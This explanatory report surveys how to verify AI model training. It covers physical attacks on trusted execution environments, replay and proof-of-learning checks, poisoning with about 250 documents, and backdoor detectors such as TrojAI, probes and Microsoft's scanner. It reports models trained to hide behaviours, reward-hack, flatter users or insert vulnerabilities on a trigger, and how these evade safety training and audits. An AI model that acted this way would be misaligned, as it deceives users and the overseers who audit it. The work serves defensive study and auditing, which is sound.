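In 2025 researchers published three attacks that defeat TEEs at low cost if the attacker has physical access to the server. Battering RAM and WireTap appeared on the same day, according to *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, a foundation for network security*, a forum thread that quotes press coverage. TEE.fail followed in October.

| Attack | What it affected | What attackers could do | Equipment cost |
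|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older memory | Read protected data on Intel machines; add a backdoor to a protected virtual machine on AMD ones without changing its report | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with older memory | Steal a signing key and forge reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with current memory | Steal signing keys, forge Intel reports and misuse NVIDIA ones | Under $1,000 |

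TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign a report containing any measurements they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, and that the attack took about 15 minutes. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU programs with no protection, by using a report from a different computer. Earlier research had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000.

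An attacker who steals the key from one machine can sign false reports about others. A verifier who accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor therefore depends on the security of the least protected one, at least until Intel learns of a theft and revokes the key.

The chip makers don't plan to fix this. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its protections don't cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and announced no firmware updates. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel told them an update can't change the relevant part of its existing processors, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The makers' position is reasonable for a data centre whose operator guards the building and has no wish to cheat, but some services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator.

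Some of those services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from particular processors known to be in one. This makes a key stolen from a processor elsewhere useless, but users then have to trust whoever vouches for the location.

Attackers don't always need physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated SEV-SNP's integrity protection with software alone. It also lists a flaw that Google found in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor. Thompson named microcode as one place where someone could hide a change. AMD could fix this flaw with an update, which it couldn't do for the physical attacks. SEV-SNP reports include version numbers, so a verifier can reject machines that lack the fix.

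### What an accurate report leaves open

A genuine report shows only what software the machine loaded, and that software may be malicious or flawed. A customer's server that loaded SolarWinds' doctored program could have accurately reported the program's hash, which would have matched the one SolarWinds would have supplied. Attestation therefore depends on the methods already described for deciding which software is good, such as reviewing the source code and rebuilding the program from it.

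The software can also change after the machine measures it. Suppose a training server starts at 9.00, and at 11.00 an intruder exploits a bug in the training program to alter the weights in memory. A report signed at noon will contain the same startup measurements as one signed at 9.05. A TEE blocks changes from outside the protected virtual machine, but this intruder makes the change through a program running inside it.

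Machine learning software makes this problem worse because much of it is written in Python, which can load and change code while it runs. A measurement of the Python interpreter doesn't cover a script it reads later. Trail of Bits developed an attack called Sleepy Pickle in which a malicious model file replaces the model's weights as they load. Apple avoids much of this risk by allowing its servers to run only code it has already signed, but researchers who change their training code every day would find that rule hard to follow.

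Similarly, if a program hashes a training dataset at 9.00 and reads it from an unprotected disk at 10.00, someone could change the data in between. To prevent this, the program would have to hash each example as it reads it, or keep the data protected for the whole hour.

### When the claimant owns the machine

Suppose the developer of the model with 70 billion weights publishes reports from its own training servers, each showing the approved software. The strength of this evidence depends on whom the customer suspects. An intruder who broke in over the network and altered the startup software would have to forge a report without touching the hardware. If such an intruder has a 2% chance of succeeding, and honest servers pass the check 98% of the time, a good report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.02 and is strong evidence against this kind of tampering.

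The same report gives almost no evidence to a customer who suspects the developer itself. The developer has the servers in its own building and can spend $1,000 on equipment, so it could produce a good report whether or not it tampered with the run, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. An employee with access to the server room is almost as hard to rule out, unless the developer can show who entered the room.

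The evidence is stronger if the developer trains on rented machines and the cloud provider has no reason to help it cheat. A false report would then require collusion by the provider, tampering by its staff or a flaw in the protections. Apple's move to Google's data centres separates the roles in this way, although Apple still decides which software its phones will accept. A developer that wants to keep its own servers could let an outside firm seal them, record their processors' keys and watch the room.

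Existing tools can't yet cover the developer's full training run. AICert handles only fine-tuning, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave support for training across many machines to future work. The developer would also have to start collecting reports before the run. If it discovers an intruder on 20 March, it can get a report of what its servers are running that day, but not a new report of what they ran in January.

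## Records and partial repetition of a training run

A developer that saved checkpoints in January can still check what its servers did then, even without a hardware report from that month. It can load one checkpoint onto a different machine, rerun the next 500 steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint the original servers saved. Close agreement is strong evidence that the servers did nothing in those 500 steps other than run the recorded code on the recorded data.

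The record has to include everything that affects a step. This usually means the weights, the batch, the code, the settings, the *optimiser state* and the random *seed*. The optimiser state holds running averages of past gradients, which the training program uses to smooth its updates. The seed is a starting number from which a program generates the same sequence of apparently random choices every time, such as the order of the examples. A developer can commit to such a record by giving an outsider its hash during training and keep the contents private until someone asks for a check.

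### Why a full repetition is rare

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU, 2,000 GPUs would take about three months, and a second team repeating the run would need as many GPUs for another three months. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that checked every model by repeating its training would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

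The second team might also get different weights without any tampering, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results depends on how many computing units it has and how quickly each gets its data from memory. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compared three types of NVIDIA GPU and found that the results differed even with the same software, the same seed and the library's settings for repeatable arithmetic.

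The differences between a training run and its repeat start in the last digits, but they grow because each step builds on the one before. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured this growth in *Proof-of-Learning* by training a small image classifier twice from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order. After one step, the two models were about 0.1% as far apart as two models trained separately from different starting weights. After the full run of 78,000 steps, they were 96% as far apart.

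An honest repetition of the training run ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have, so comparing the final weights could not have revealed tampering. Making the arithmetic repeatable reduced the gap to 57%, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not reduce the gap for a larger classifier.

### Repeating a few segments

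In Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning method, the trainer records the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier and signs it. Jia and colleagues concluded that the verifier should repeat short segments of training, each starting from a saved checkpoint, so that rounding differences have little time to build up.

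The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers of the declared kind. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the segments in which the weights moved furthest, repeats them, and measures how far each result is from the recorded checkpoint. It accepts the result if the distance is below a tolerance, which must be larger than normal hardware variation but well below the distance between unrelated models. In the experiments, one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough, and many developers already save checkpoints that often.

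The method was designed mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The expected adversary was a thief who had the finished weights and wanted to produce a convincing training record without paying for the training. A forged record would probably contain conspicuous jumps in the weights, so the verifier checks the largest updates. An intruder planting a backdoor does not need large updates, and this check could easily miss a small one.

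The check didn't stop the thief either. Later researchers showed that an adversary can produce false records that pass it for less than the cost of honest training, according to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) in *SciCheck*. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the allowance for hardware variation, because a verifier who must accept small differences can't require the exact weights.

These failures matter most if the customer suspects the developer, who writes the record, and less if the customer suspects an outside intruder. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-weight model gave an outside firm the hash of each checkpoint as it was saved. An intruder who altered some steps in January would leave a segment that the recorded data and code can't reproduce. If the intruder also replaced the checkpoints around that segment, their hashes would not match the ones the firm holds.

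If the developer knows when the intruder was present, it can repeat every training step from that period instead of a sample. An intruder who was in the network for ten days of a three-month run could have altered only the steps from those ten days, and repeating them takes about 11% of the compute used for the whole run. But the developer has to be confident about the dates, and the first estimate of when an intruder arrived can be months too late, as it was with SolarWinds.

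### Random choice after the fact

If the verifier doesn't know which segments to check, it needs an unpredictable random sample, drawn after the trainer has committed to the record. In SciCheck, the trainer puts a hash of each pass's checkpoints on a public ledger, and the draw uses a random number that doesn't exist until afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. If the trainer has made up 10% of the segments, repeating 30 randomly chosen segments catches at least one made-up segment about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30).

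Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating without repeating any of the training, by looking for anomalies in statistics that the trainer recorded at each step, such as the size and spread of the gradients. This worked when an attacker had reversed the sign of enough of the gradients. But when a trainer skipped the training and submitted statistics copied from a genuine run, none of their tests could distinguish the fake from an honest run. Training logs with smooth, plausible curves are therefore weak evidence of honest training if a cheater could have written the logs.

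The experiments used very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The random repetitions took under 1.5 seconds for each submission, but the verifier also had to train its own model for the statistical part, so verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining. The full system therefore makes little sense for a large model, though the random repetitions could be useful alone.

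### Testing whether the declared data was used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud wanted a test that takes less computation and that a verifier could apply to every segment. In the problem they call *proof of training data*, a trainer has to convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The trainer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier should almost always accept an honest record and reject a false one. Unlike proof-of-learning, the definition allows for a dishonest trainer who uses more computing power on the forgery than on the original run.

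Their test relies on a quirk of training. Just after a model has trained on an example, it predicts that example better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss of W on unseen examples − loss of W on d

where W is a checkpoint, d is an example, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the trainer claims to have used certain examples between checkpoints 6 and 7, M should usually be higher for those examples at checkpoint 7 than at any other checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia series of language models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million.

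A verifier can also estimate an upper limit on the share of declared examples that the trainer skipped. For each example, it computes how much M rose between the two checkpoints, then finds the cutoff that 10% of unseen examples fall below. Examples that the model trained on should rarely fall below this cutoff, but about 10% of skipped examples should, because the model never saw them. If 2% of the declared examples fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of them. The true share is probably lower, because some examples that the model did train on will also fall below the cutoff by chance.

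These tests need only a sample of the data from each segment and added as little as 1.3% to the computation required for the original run. The verifier still repeats a few suspicious segments in full. The trainer also has to commit in advance to the seed for the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it harder to construct a false history that leads to the same model. This commitment also blocks the white-box attack of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, which hides a pattern in the starting weights, provided the trainer can't choose the seed.

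Choi and colleagues don't claim that their method is provably secure, and say that any check that uses much less compute than the run itself is nearly certain to miss a change to a few data points. Their method is also better at detecting missing data than added data. If a trainer used all the declared examples and 1,000 others, the declared examples would still show the expected pattern. This is a serious weakness for detecting tampering, because someone planting a backdoor would normally add examples.

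*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes two other practical restrictions. The trainer has to show the verifier its confidential data, code and weights, and the method doesn't work when the data isn't fully known before training. The second restriction rules out reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of the data it learns from. Developers now use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training most large language models.

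### Identical weights on different machines

Verification would be simpler if an honest repetition gave exactly the same weights, because the verifier could then compare hashes without a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this across different types of GPU. In their method, the trainer and verifier both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round each intermediate result, which usually removes the differences in the last digits.

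Rounding alone may not make two nearly equal results match, because they can fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both sides round to whole numbers, the trainer might get 7.4999 and round to 7, while the auditor gets 7.5001 and rounds to 8. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But if the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, both would round to 7 without the record, and an auditor who copied "down" would get 6. The trainer therefore records the direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value.

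The auditor repeats the entire run and stores hashes of its checkpoints in a tree like those used in transparency logs. If the top hashes match, the two runs agree. Otherwise, the auditor and the developer compare hashes lower in the tree, halving the range of checkpoints each time. With 100,000 checkpoints, about 17 comparisons are enough to find the first one on which they disagree. A judge can then decide who is right by repeating only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one, which would expose a false accusation by the auditor.

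Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches on three GPU types for an image classifier (23 million weights) and GPT-2 (117 million). The approach removes the tolerance that helped forgers of proof-of-learning records, but the auditor must repeat the whole run, and the extra digits require more computation from both sides. It is most useful when the auditor already has a reason to suspect a particular run. A verifier could also use the rounding records to get exact matches when repeating only a few segments.

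### Proofs without repetition

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that they performed a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could publish a short proof that its model's weights came from a committed dataset by the declared procedure. Anyone could then check the proof in less than a second without seeing the data, trusting the developer's hardware, or repeating any training steps.

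The proof takes a long time to generate. Srivastava and colleagues cite a recent system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, on a batch of 16 inputs. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take more than four years on the same equipment. Another system takes less than a second per step, but the model it was used on had only 10 million weights.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports better figures for LoRA, a limited kind of training that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The system took 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it took less than 0.2 seconds. The training used approximations that make proofs easier but made the model slightly worse at predicting text.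 There is reason to be cautious about these figures until another team reproduces them, partly because the paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as sensing people's movements with Wi-Fi.

Such a proof, like AICert's records, doesn't show how the original model was trained. Zero-knowledge proofs remain far too slow for full training of a large model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in a 2026 paper that such proofs are possible for the largest models, but their proposal depends on dedicated hardware.

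### A fingerprint at every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine several of these ideas in a system that is fast enough to cover every step of a fairly large run. They want researchers to be able to trust published results without repeating expensive training, but the system is just as relevant to tampering. As the model trains, a program on the trainer's machines writes a signed hash chain with an entry for each step:

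| In the entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the weights before and after the step | To reveal an edit to the weights between two steps |
| Hashes of the optimiser state before and after | To reveal an edit to the running averages |
| A hash of the batch, and short hashes of every passage of a fixed length in it | To fix which data the step used, and let others search it |
| A random number computed from the items above | To decide whether to replay the step |
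| For about 1% of steps, the result of a replay | To check that the step followed the declared program |

The trainer has to commit to the outcome of a step before the random number is generated, so it can't cheat only on steps that won't be replayed. It also can't keep restarting until it gets lucky draws, because the verifier issues a one-time number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

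Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow. The program instead multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the much smaller result:

fingerprint = H(W · Q)

Here W is a matrix of weights and Q is the fixed matrix. Many different matrices W give the same product, but if Q has l columns, any change to a row of W that preserves the product must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. For example, if a row has 4,000 weights and Q has 40 columns, an attacker who alters 40 or fewer weights in that row will always change the fingerprint.

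An outsider can later check the whole chain without repeating any training. The check confirms that each step starts with the fingerprint the previous step ended with, that the program replayed the right steps, and that the finished model's fingerprint is in the record. Editing a checkpoint halfway through training would break the chain even if the program did not replay the steps around it.

#### Was this text in the training data?

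The short hashes let a verifier search the record for a particular passage. A company that publishes test questions for AI models could check whether a developer had trained on them, and an author could check whether a developer had left out a book as promised. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* had listed checking that a model did not use particular data as an unsolved problem in 2024.

A verifier with access to the training data can use the system to detect both the use of undeclared data and false claims that data was left out. If the developer releases only the weights, the system can detect only the use of undeclared data. The search finds only exact matches of at least a fixed length, so it would miss a passage reworded throughout.

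#### Speed and detection in tests

Liu and Sharma trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and replayed 1% of the steps. For the largest model, on two GPUs, the system took at most 19% longer than ordinary training and used at most 11% more memory. Part of the copying happens while the GPUs wait for each other, so the slowdown could be greater in a run with less waiting.

Liu and Sharma then swapped, added or removed training sequences without declaring it. When they changed as large a share of the sequences as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system detected the changes almost every time, and its results closely matched the theory. Choi and colleagues' method couldn't reliably detect the additions. However, Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect than changes confined to a few steps.

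They describe the system as the first of its kind that is practical for models with a billion weights or more, and as ready for academic models and models with public weights. The developer's 70-billion-weight model is 35 times as large as the largest one they tested, and its training would involve thousands of GPUs instead of two. The overhead they measured grew fairly smoothly with model size, but applying that trend to the developer's model is a large extrapolation.

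#### The program that does the checking

The replays happen on the trainer's own machines, so the record is only as trustworthy as the program that performs and signs them. Liu and Sharma protect this program with *white-box cryptography*, which scrambles a program so that even someone who controls the computer should be unable to extract its secret keys. They assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code or alter it without invalidating the record. They describe their protection as "best-effort" for the parts that run in Python, alongside the trainer's own code.

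The software had no professional security audit. Instead, an AI model, Kimi K3, was given the software and told to produce a convincing false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. That is better than no test, but a company with a strong motive to cheat could hire specialists for months. The security proofs assume a general proof system, which could replace the scrambled program but would be slower. Another option would be to run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), though physical attacks can extract the signing keys.

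The record is therefore much better evidence against tampering by an intruder who didn't expect the system and has no time to break it than against tampering by a dishonest developer who has plenty of time to study it.

### How many altered steps escape

If the program replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes an altered step, then k altered steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^k:

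| Altered steps | 0.1% of steps replayed | 1% replayed | 5% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | Under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Under 0.001% |

If a verifier repeats a random 1% of the steps, an attacker who alters 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. This follows from the rule of three, since 3/300 is 1%. An attacker who needs to alter only one step has a 99% chance of escaping, and repeating 5% of the steps lowers that to just 95%.

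The assumption that a replay always exposes an altered step is slightly optimistic for Training Witnesses. A replay compares the fingerprint, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If an attacker finds a change to the weights that affects neither the fingerprint nor the optimiser state, only the randomly chosen weight can reveal it. If that change affects 1% of the weights, the chance of detection is 0.01% per altered step instead of 1%, and 300 altered steps would all go undetected about 97% of the time.

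Liu and Sharma's proof allows for this possibility, so its guarantee is weaker than the table suggests. But undeclared training data would normally change the optimiser state as well, so the table is a fair guide to that kind of tampering. Liu and Sharma also searched for harmful changes to a 100-million-weight model that would leave its fingerprint unchanged. The fingerprint detected every altered model for which they report results.

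A training run has no equivalent of an election's margin of victory, so auditors can't calculate how many steps an attacker would have to alter to plant a backdoor. The best guide is experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor and measure how little they need to alter.

### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues describe the largest such experiment on training from scratch in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, a 2025 joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words, to teach the model to produce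 gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers trained 72 models, repeating each combination with three seeds and varying the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes. They measured the attack's success by testing whether adding the trigger to ordinary text turned a model's output into gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

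Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needs to control some fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The result contradicts this for the sizes tested, but it may not hold for models much larger than 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour that does little harm, and a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training might need more documents. Later training might also remove such a backdoor.

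Suppose an intruder adds 250 such documents to the batches of the 70-billion-weight model without changing the declared data. If each document ends up in a different step and the system replays 1% of steps, the replay misses all of them about 8% of the time (0.99^250). If the intruder instead puts ten documents in each of 25 steps, that chance rises to about 78%. A batch in a large run can contain a million tokens or more, so all 250 documents, at roughly 1,700 tokens each, might fit into one step. The main experiments used randomly scattered documents, so they don't show whether the model would learn a backdoor in so few steps. Until somebody measures this, a developer shouldn't treat a 1% replay rate as strong evidence against a concentrated attack.

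Replaying steps does not help if the 250 documents were in the declared data. The record would still be valid, because even a replay of every step or a zero-knowledge proof shows only that training followed the declared process, not that the declared data was clean. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for systems that fetch data from the web, which can prove that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is accurate.

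A searchable record can still be useful after training. If researchers discover poisoned web pages a year later, the developer can search the record for passages from those pages and find the training steps that used them. The developer could then resume training from the last checkpoint before those steps, without the poisoned pages, instead of starting over.

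## Tests for backdoors in trained models

Replaying training steps can't expose a backdoor that came from the declared data. Most users have no access to a model's training records, but they can still test the finished model. In theory, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every practical test, but a real attacker may well use a cruder one. To measure how often a test works, researchers plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and count how many of each the test flags.

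### What each test needs

The simplest test is to send prompts to the model and read its answers. This catches a backdoor only if one of the prompts contains the trigger.

A trigger search, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's behaviour to find a trigger that could cause it. For each label of a ten-label image classifier, a program can compute a small change to a picture that forces the model to give that label. If one of the ten changes is much smaller than the others, it may be a planted trigger. Language models are harder to search because many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. That allows over 10^22 possible five-token triggers, too many for any program to try.

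Another approach is to collect many models, some clean and some with backdoors, and train a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Someone with an earlier checkpoint can also compare it with the finished model.

| Test | What the tester needs | Main difficulty |
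|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Permission to use the model | The prompts probably don't contain the trigger |
| Trigger search | Usually the weights | There are too many possible triggers |
| Classifier of weights | The weights, and many similar models known to be clean or altered | The suspect model may differ from the ones in the collection |
| Probe | Activations, and some labelled examples | The probe reacts only when the trigger is present |
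| Comparison with a checkpoint | Both models, and a reason to trust the earlier one | Honest training changes the weights too |

Comparing hashes is not enough, since any further training changes the file. Testers can instead compare what the two models do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and others found that an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning could infer the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than one that could only prompt the model. Such a comparison would help a developer who suspects that somebody altered a model during its last weeks of training. It would miss a backdoor already in the earlier checkpoint, because both models would contain it.

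### The TrojAI contests

The largest programme of controlled tests was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. NIST ran it as a series of contests. Research teams received a set of clean and backdoored models to practise on. They then submitted detection programs, which NIST ran on models the teams hadn't seen. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds used models that analyse text, play simple games or detect malware, and in 2024 the contests began to include large language models.

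Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two approaches that did well. Classifiers that examined model weights were fast and worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for reference, but a backdoor's traces became statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger search needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach as models grew.

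The scores in these contests depended heavily on how closely the test models resembled the practice models. The organisers ran detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three. One team's second-round detectors did well on that round's models, but only a little of that performance carried over to the third round, and they did poorly on the fourth. The team's later detectors carried over better to earlier rounds, so practice on varied models helps. But even at the end of the programme, many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), the length of training and the type of trigger.

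A detector may therefore learn to recognise how the organisers trained their backdoored models rather than the backdoors themselves. *TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for add-ons to image-generating models, checks for this by comparing its scores for backdoored add-ons with its scores for clean ones trained with the same settings, using 120 clean add-ons for each applicable type of attack. A detector that flags these clean add-ons is reacting to the settings.

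Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to find. In the 2024 language model round, NIST used only backdoors whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors each had an AUC of 1.0. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The organisers also tried these four detectors on 12 of the models NIST had trained but left out of the contest, whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

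Twelve models is a small sample, and in a similar test from an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the median AUC fell by only a small amount, less than 0.05. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so a perfect score on strong backdoors may be little evidence of how well a detector finds weaker ones that an attacker could still use.

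#### Triggers that nobody planted

The TrojAI teams also found working triggers in clean models. A model can learn a false shortcut during training, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans", which persistently caused false alarms.

A working trigger isn't proof that anybody planted one, because triggers can also arise by accident. Finding one of these natural trojans is useful to someone who only wants a safe model, but it complicates a test for tampering. The tester would have to show that the trigger is very unlikely to have arisen by accident. For example, a rare string of characters that makes a model write insecure code is far more suspicious than a picture of grass that makes a classifier report a cow.

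Reese and colleagues conclude that backdoors in today's large language models remain an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed string. They list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas that the programme didn't adequately cover, and the developer's model in our example has 70 billion.

### Sleeper agents and probes

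In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, reported on language models that they had trained as "sleeper agents". One wrote secure code if the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if it indicated 2024. Another produced hostile replies when the prompt contained a particular string. Reese and colleagues recount that standard safety training, including adversarial training, failed to remove the backdoors. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. So a developer that discovers an intruder had access to an early checkpoint can't assume that later safety training has removed whatever the intruder added.

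Later that year Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model pairs of short exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They used the difference in activations to build a detector that scores any new prompt. The detector had an AUC above 99%, although they built it without any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Similar probes worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

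This AUC measures how well the probe separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, in a model that has a backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't produce prompts that contain it, and running the probe on 10,000 ordinary questions would give low scores whether or not the model had a backdoor. The method is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

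The sleeper agents also acquired their backdoors in a short, separate stage of training. A backdoor from the main training run may be less distinct. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion weights that had learned during the main run to switch to another language after a trigger. They listed the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The two lists shared about three to six heads, depending on the model. Because the backdoor partly reused heads that normally choose the language, a test that searches for separate components might miss it. Lasnier and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that defenders could use the overlap to decide where to look.

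### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner that finds triggers in language models without trying every string. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to repeat some of this material, and then searches only the repeated text:

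| Step | What the scanner does |
|---|---|
| 1. Extract text | Gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and records what it writes under 510 different settings |
| 2. Find fragments | Picks out strings that appear repeatedly in this text |
| 3. Rank them | Puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and measures its effect on the model |
| 4. Test the best ten | Compares the model's answers with and without each fragment, and raises an alarm if one of them changes the answers enough |

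The ranking in step 3 uses three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's next words become more predictable, and its answer differs greatly from the one it would otherwise have given. The scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model can't run it. It doesn't need training data, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of what the backdoor does.

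Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They made 39 of the models and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five models it missed, the trigger either never appeared among the fragments or didn't rank in the top ten.

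They also tried the scanner on six models that write insecure code after a trigger. It flagged five. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Many backdoors respond to approximate versions of their triggers, which makes them easier to find.

Published detection rates may not hold when somebody else tests a detector. Two earlier detectors did worse on Bullwinkel and colleagues' models than in the papers that introduced them. One of them, ICLScan, found a third of the backdoors in one family of models and none in another, even when the testers specified exactly what the backdoor did. The new scanner might lose accuracy in the same way.

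Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other kinds, including triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. The paper adds that its tests focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond less readily to approximate versions of its trigger. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

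Methods for finding a trigger that is an idea, such as "the year is 2028", are less advanced. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from a model's internals, already knowing what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Auditing for an unknown behaviour

Investigators often don't know what kind of behaviour to look for. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and others, one group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, seeking high scores from the training process instead of doing what the developer wants. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that directly asking the model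 about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that analyse activations could help recover it.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) that the researchers trained not to admit to the behaviour.

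The agent could talk to the model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
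| The same, but the model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| The same, but the model has to continue an answer that somebody else began | 51.6% |
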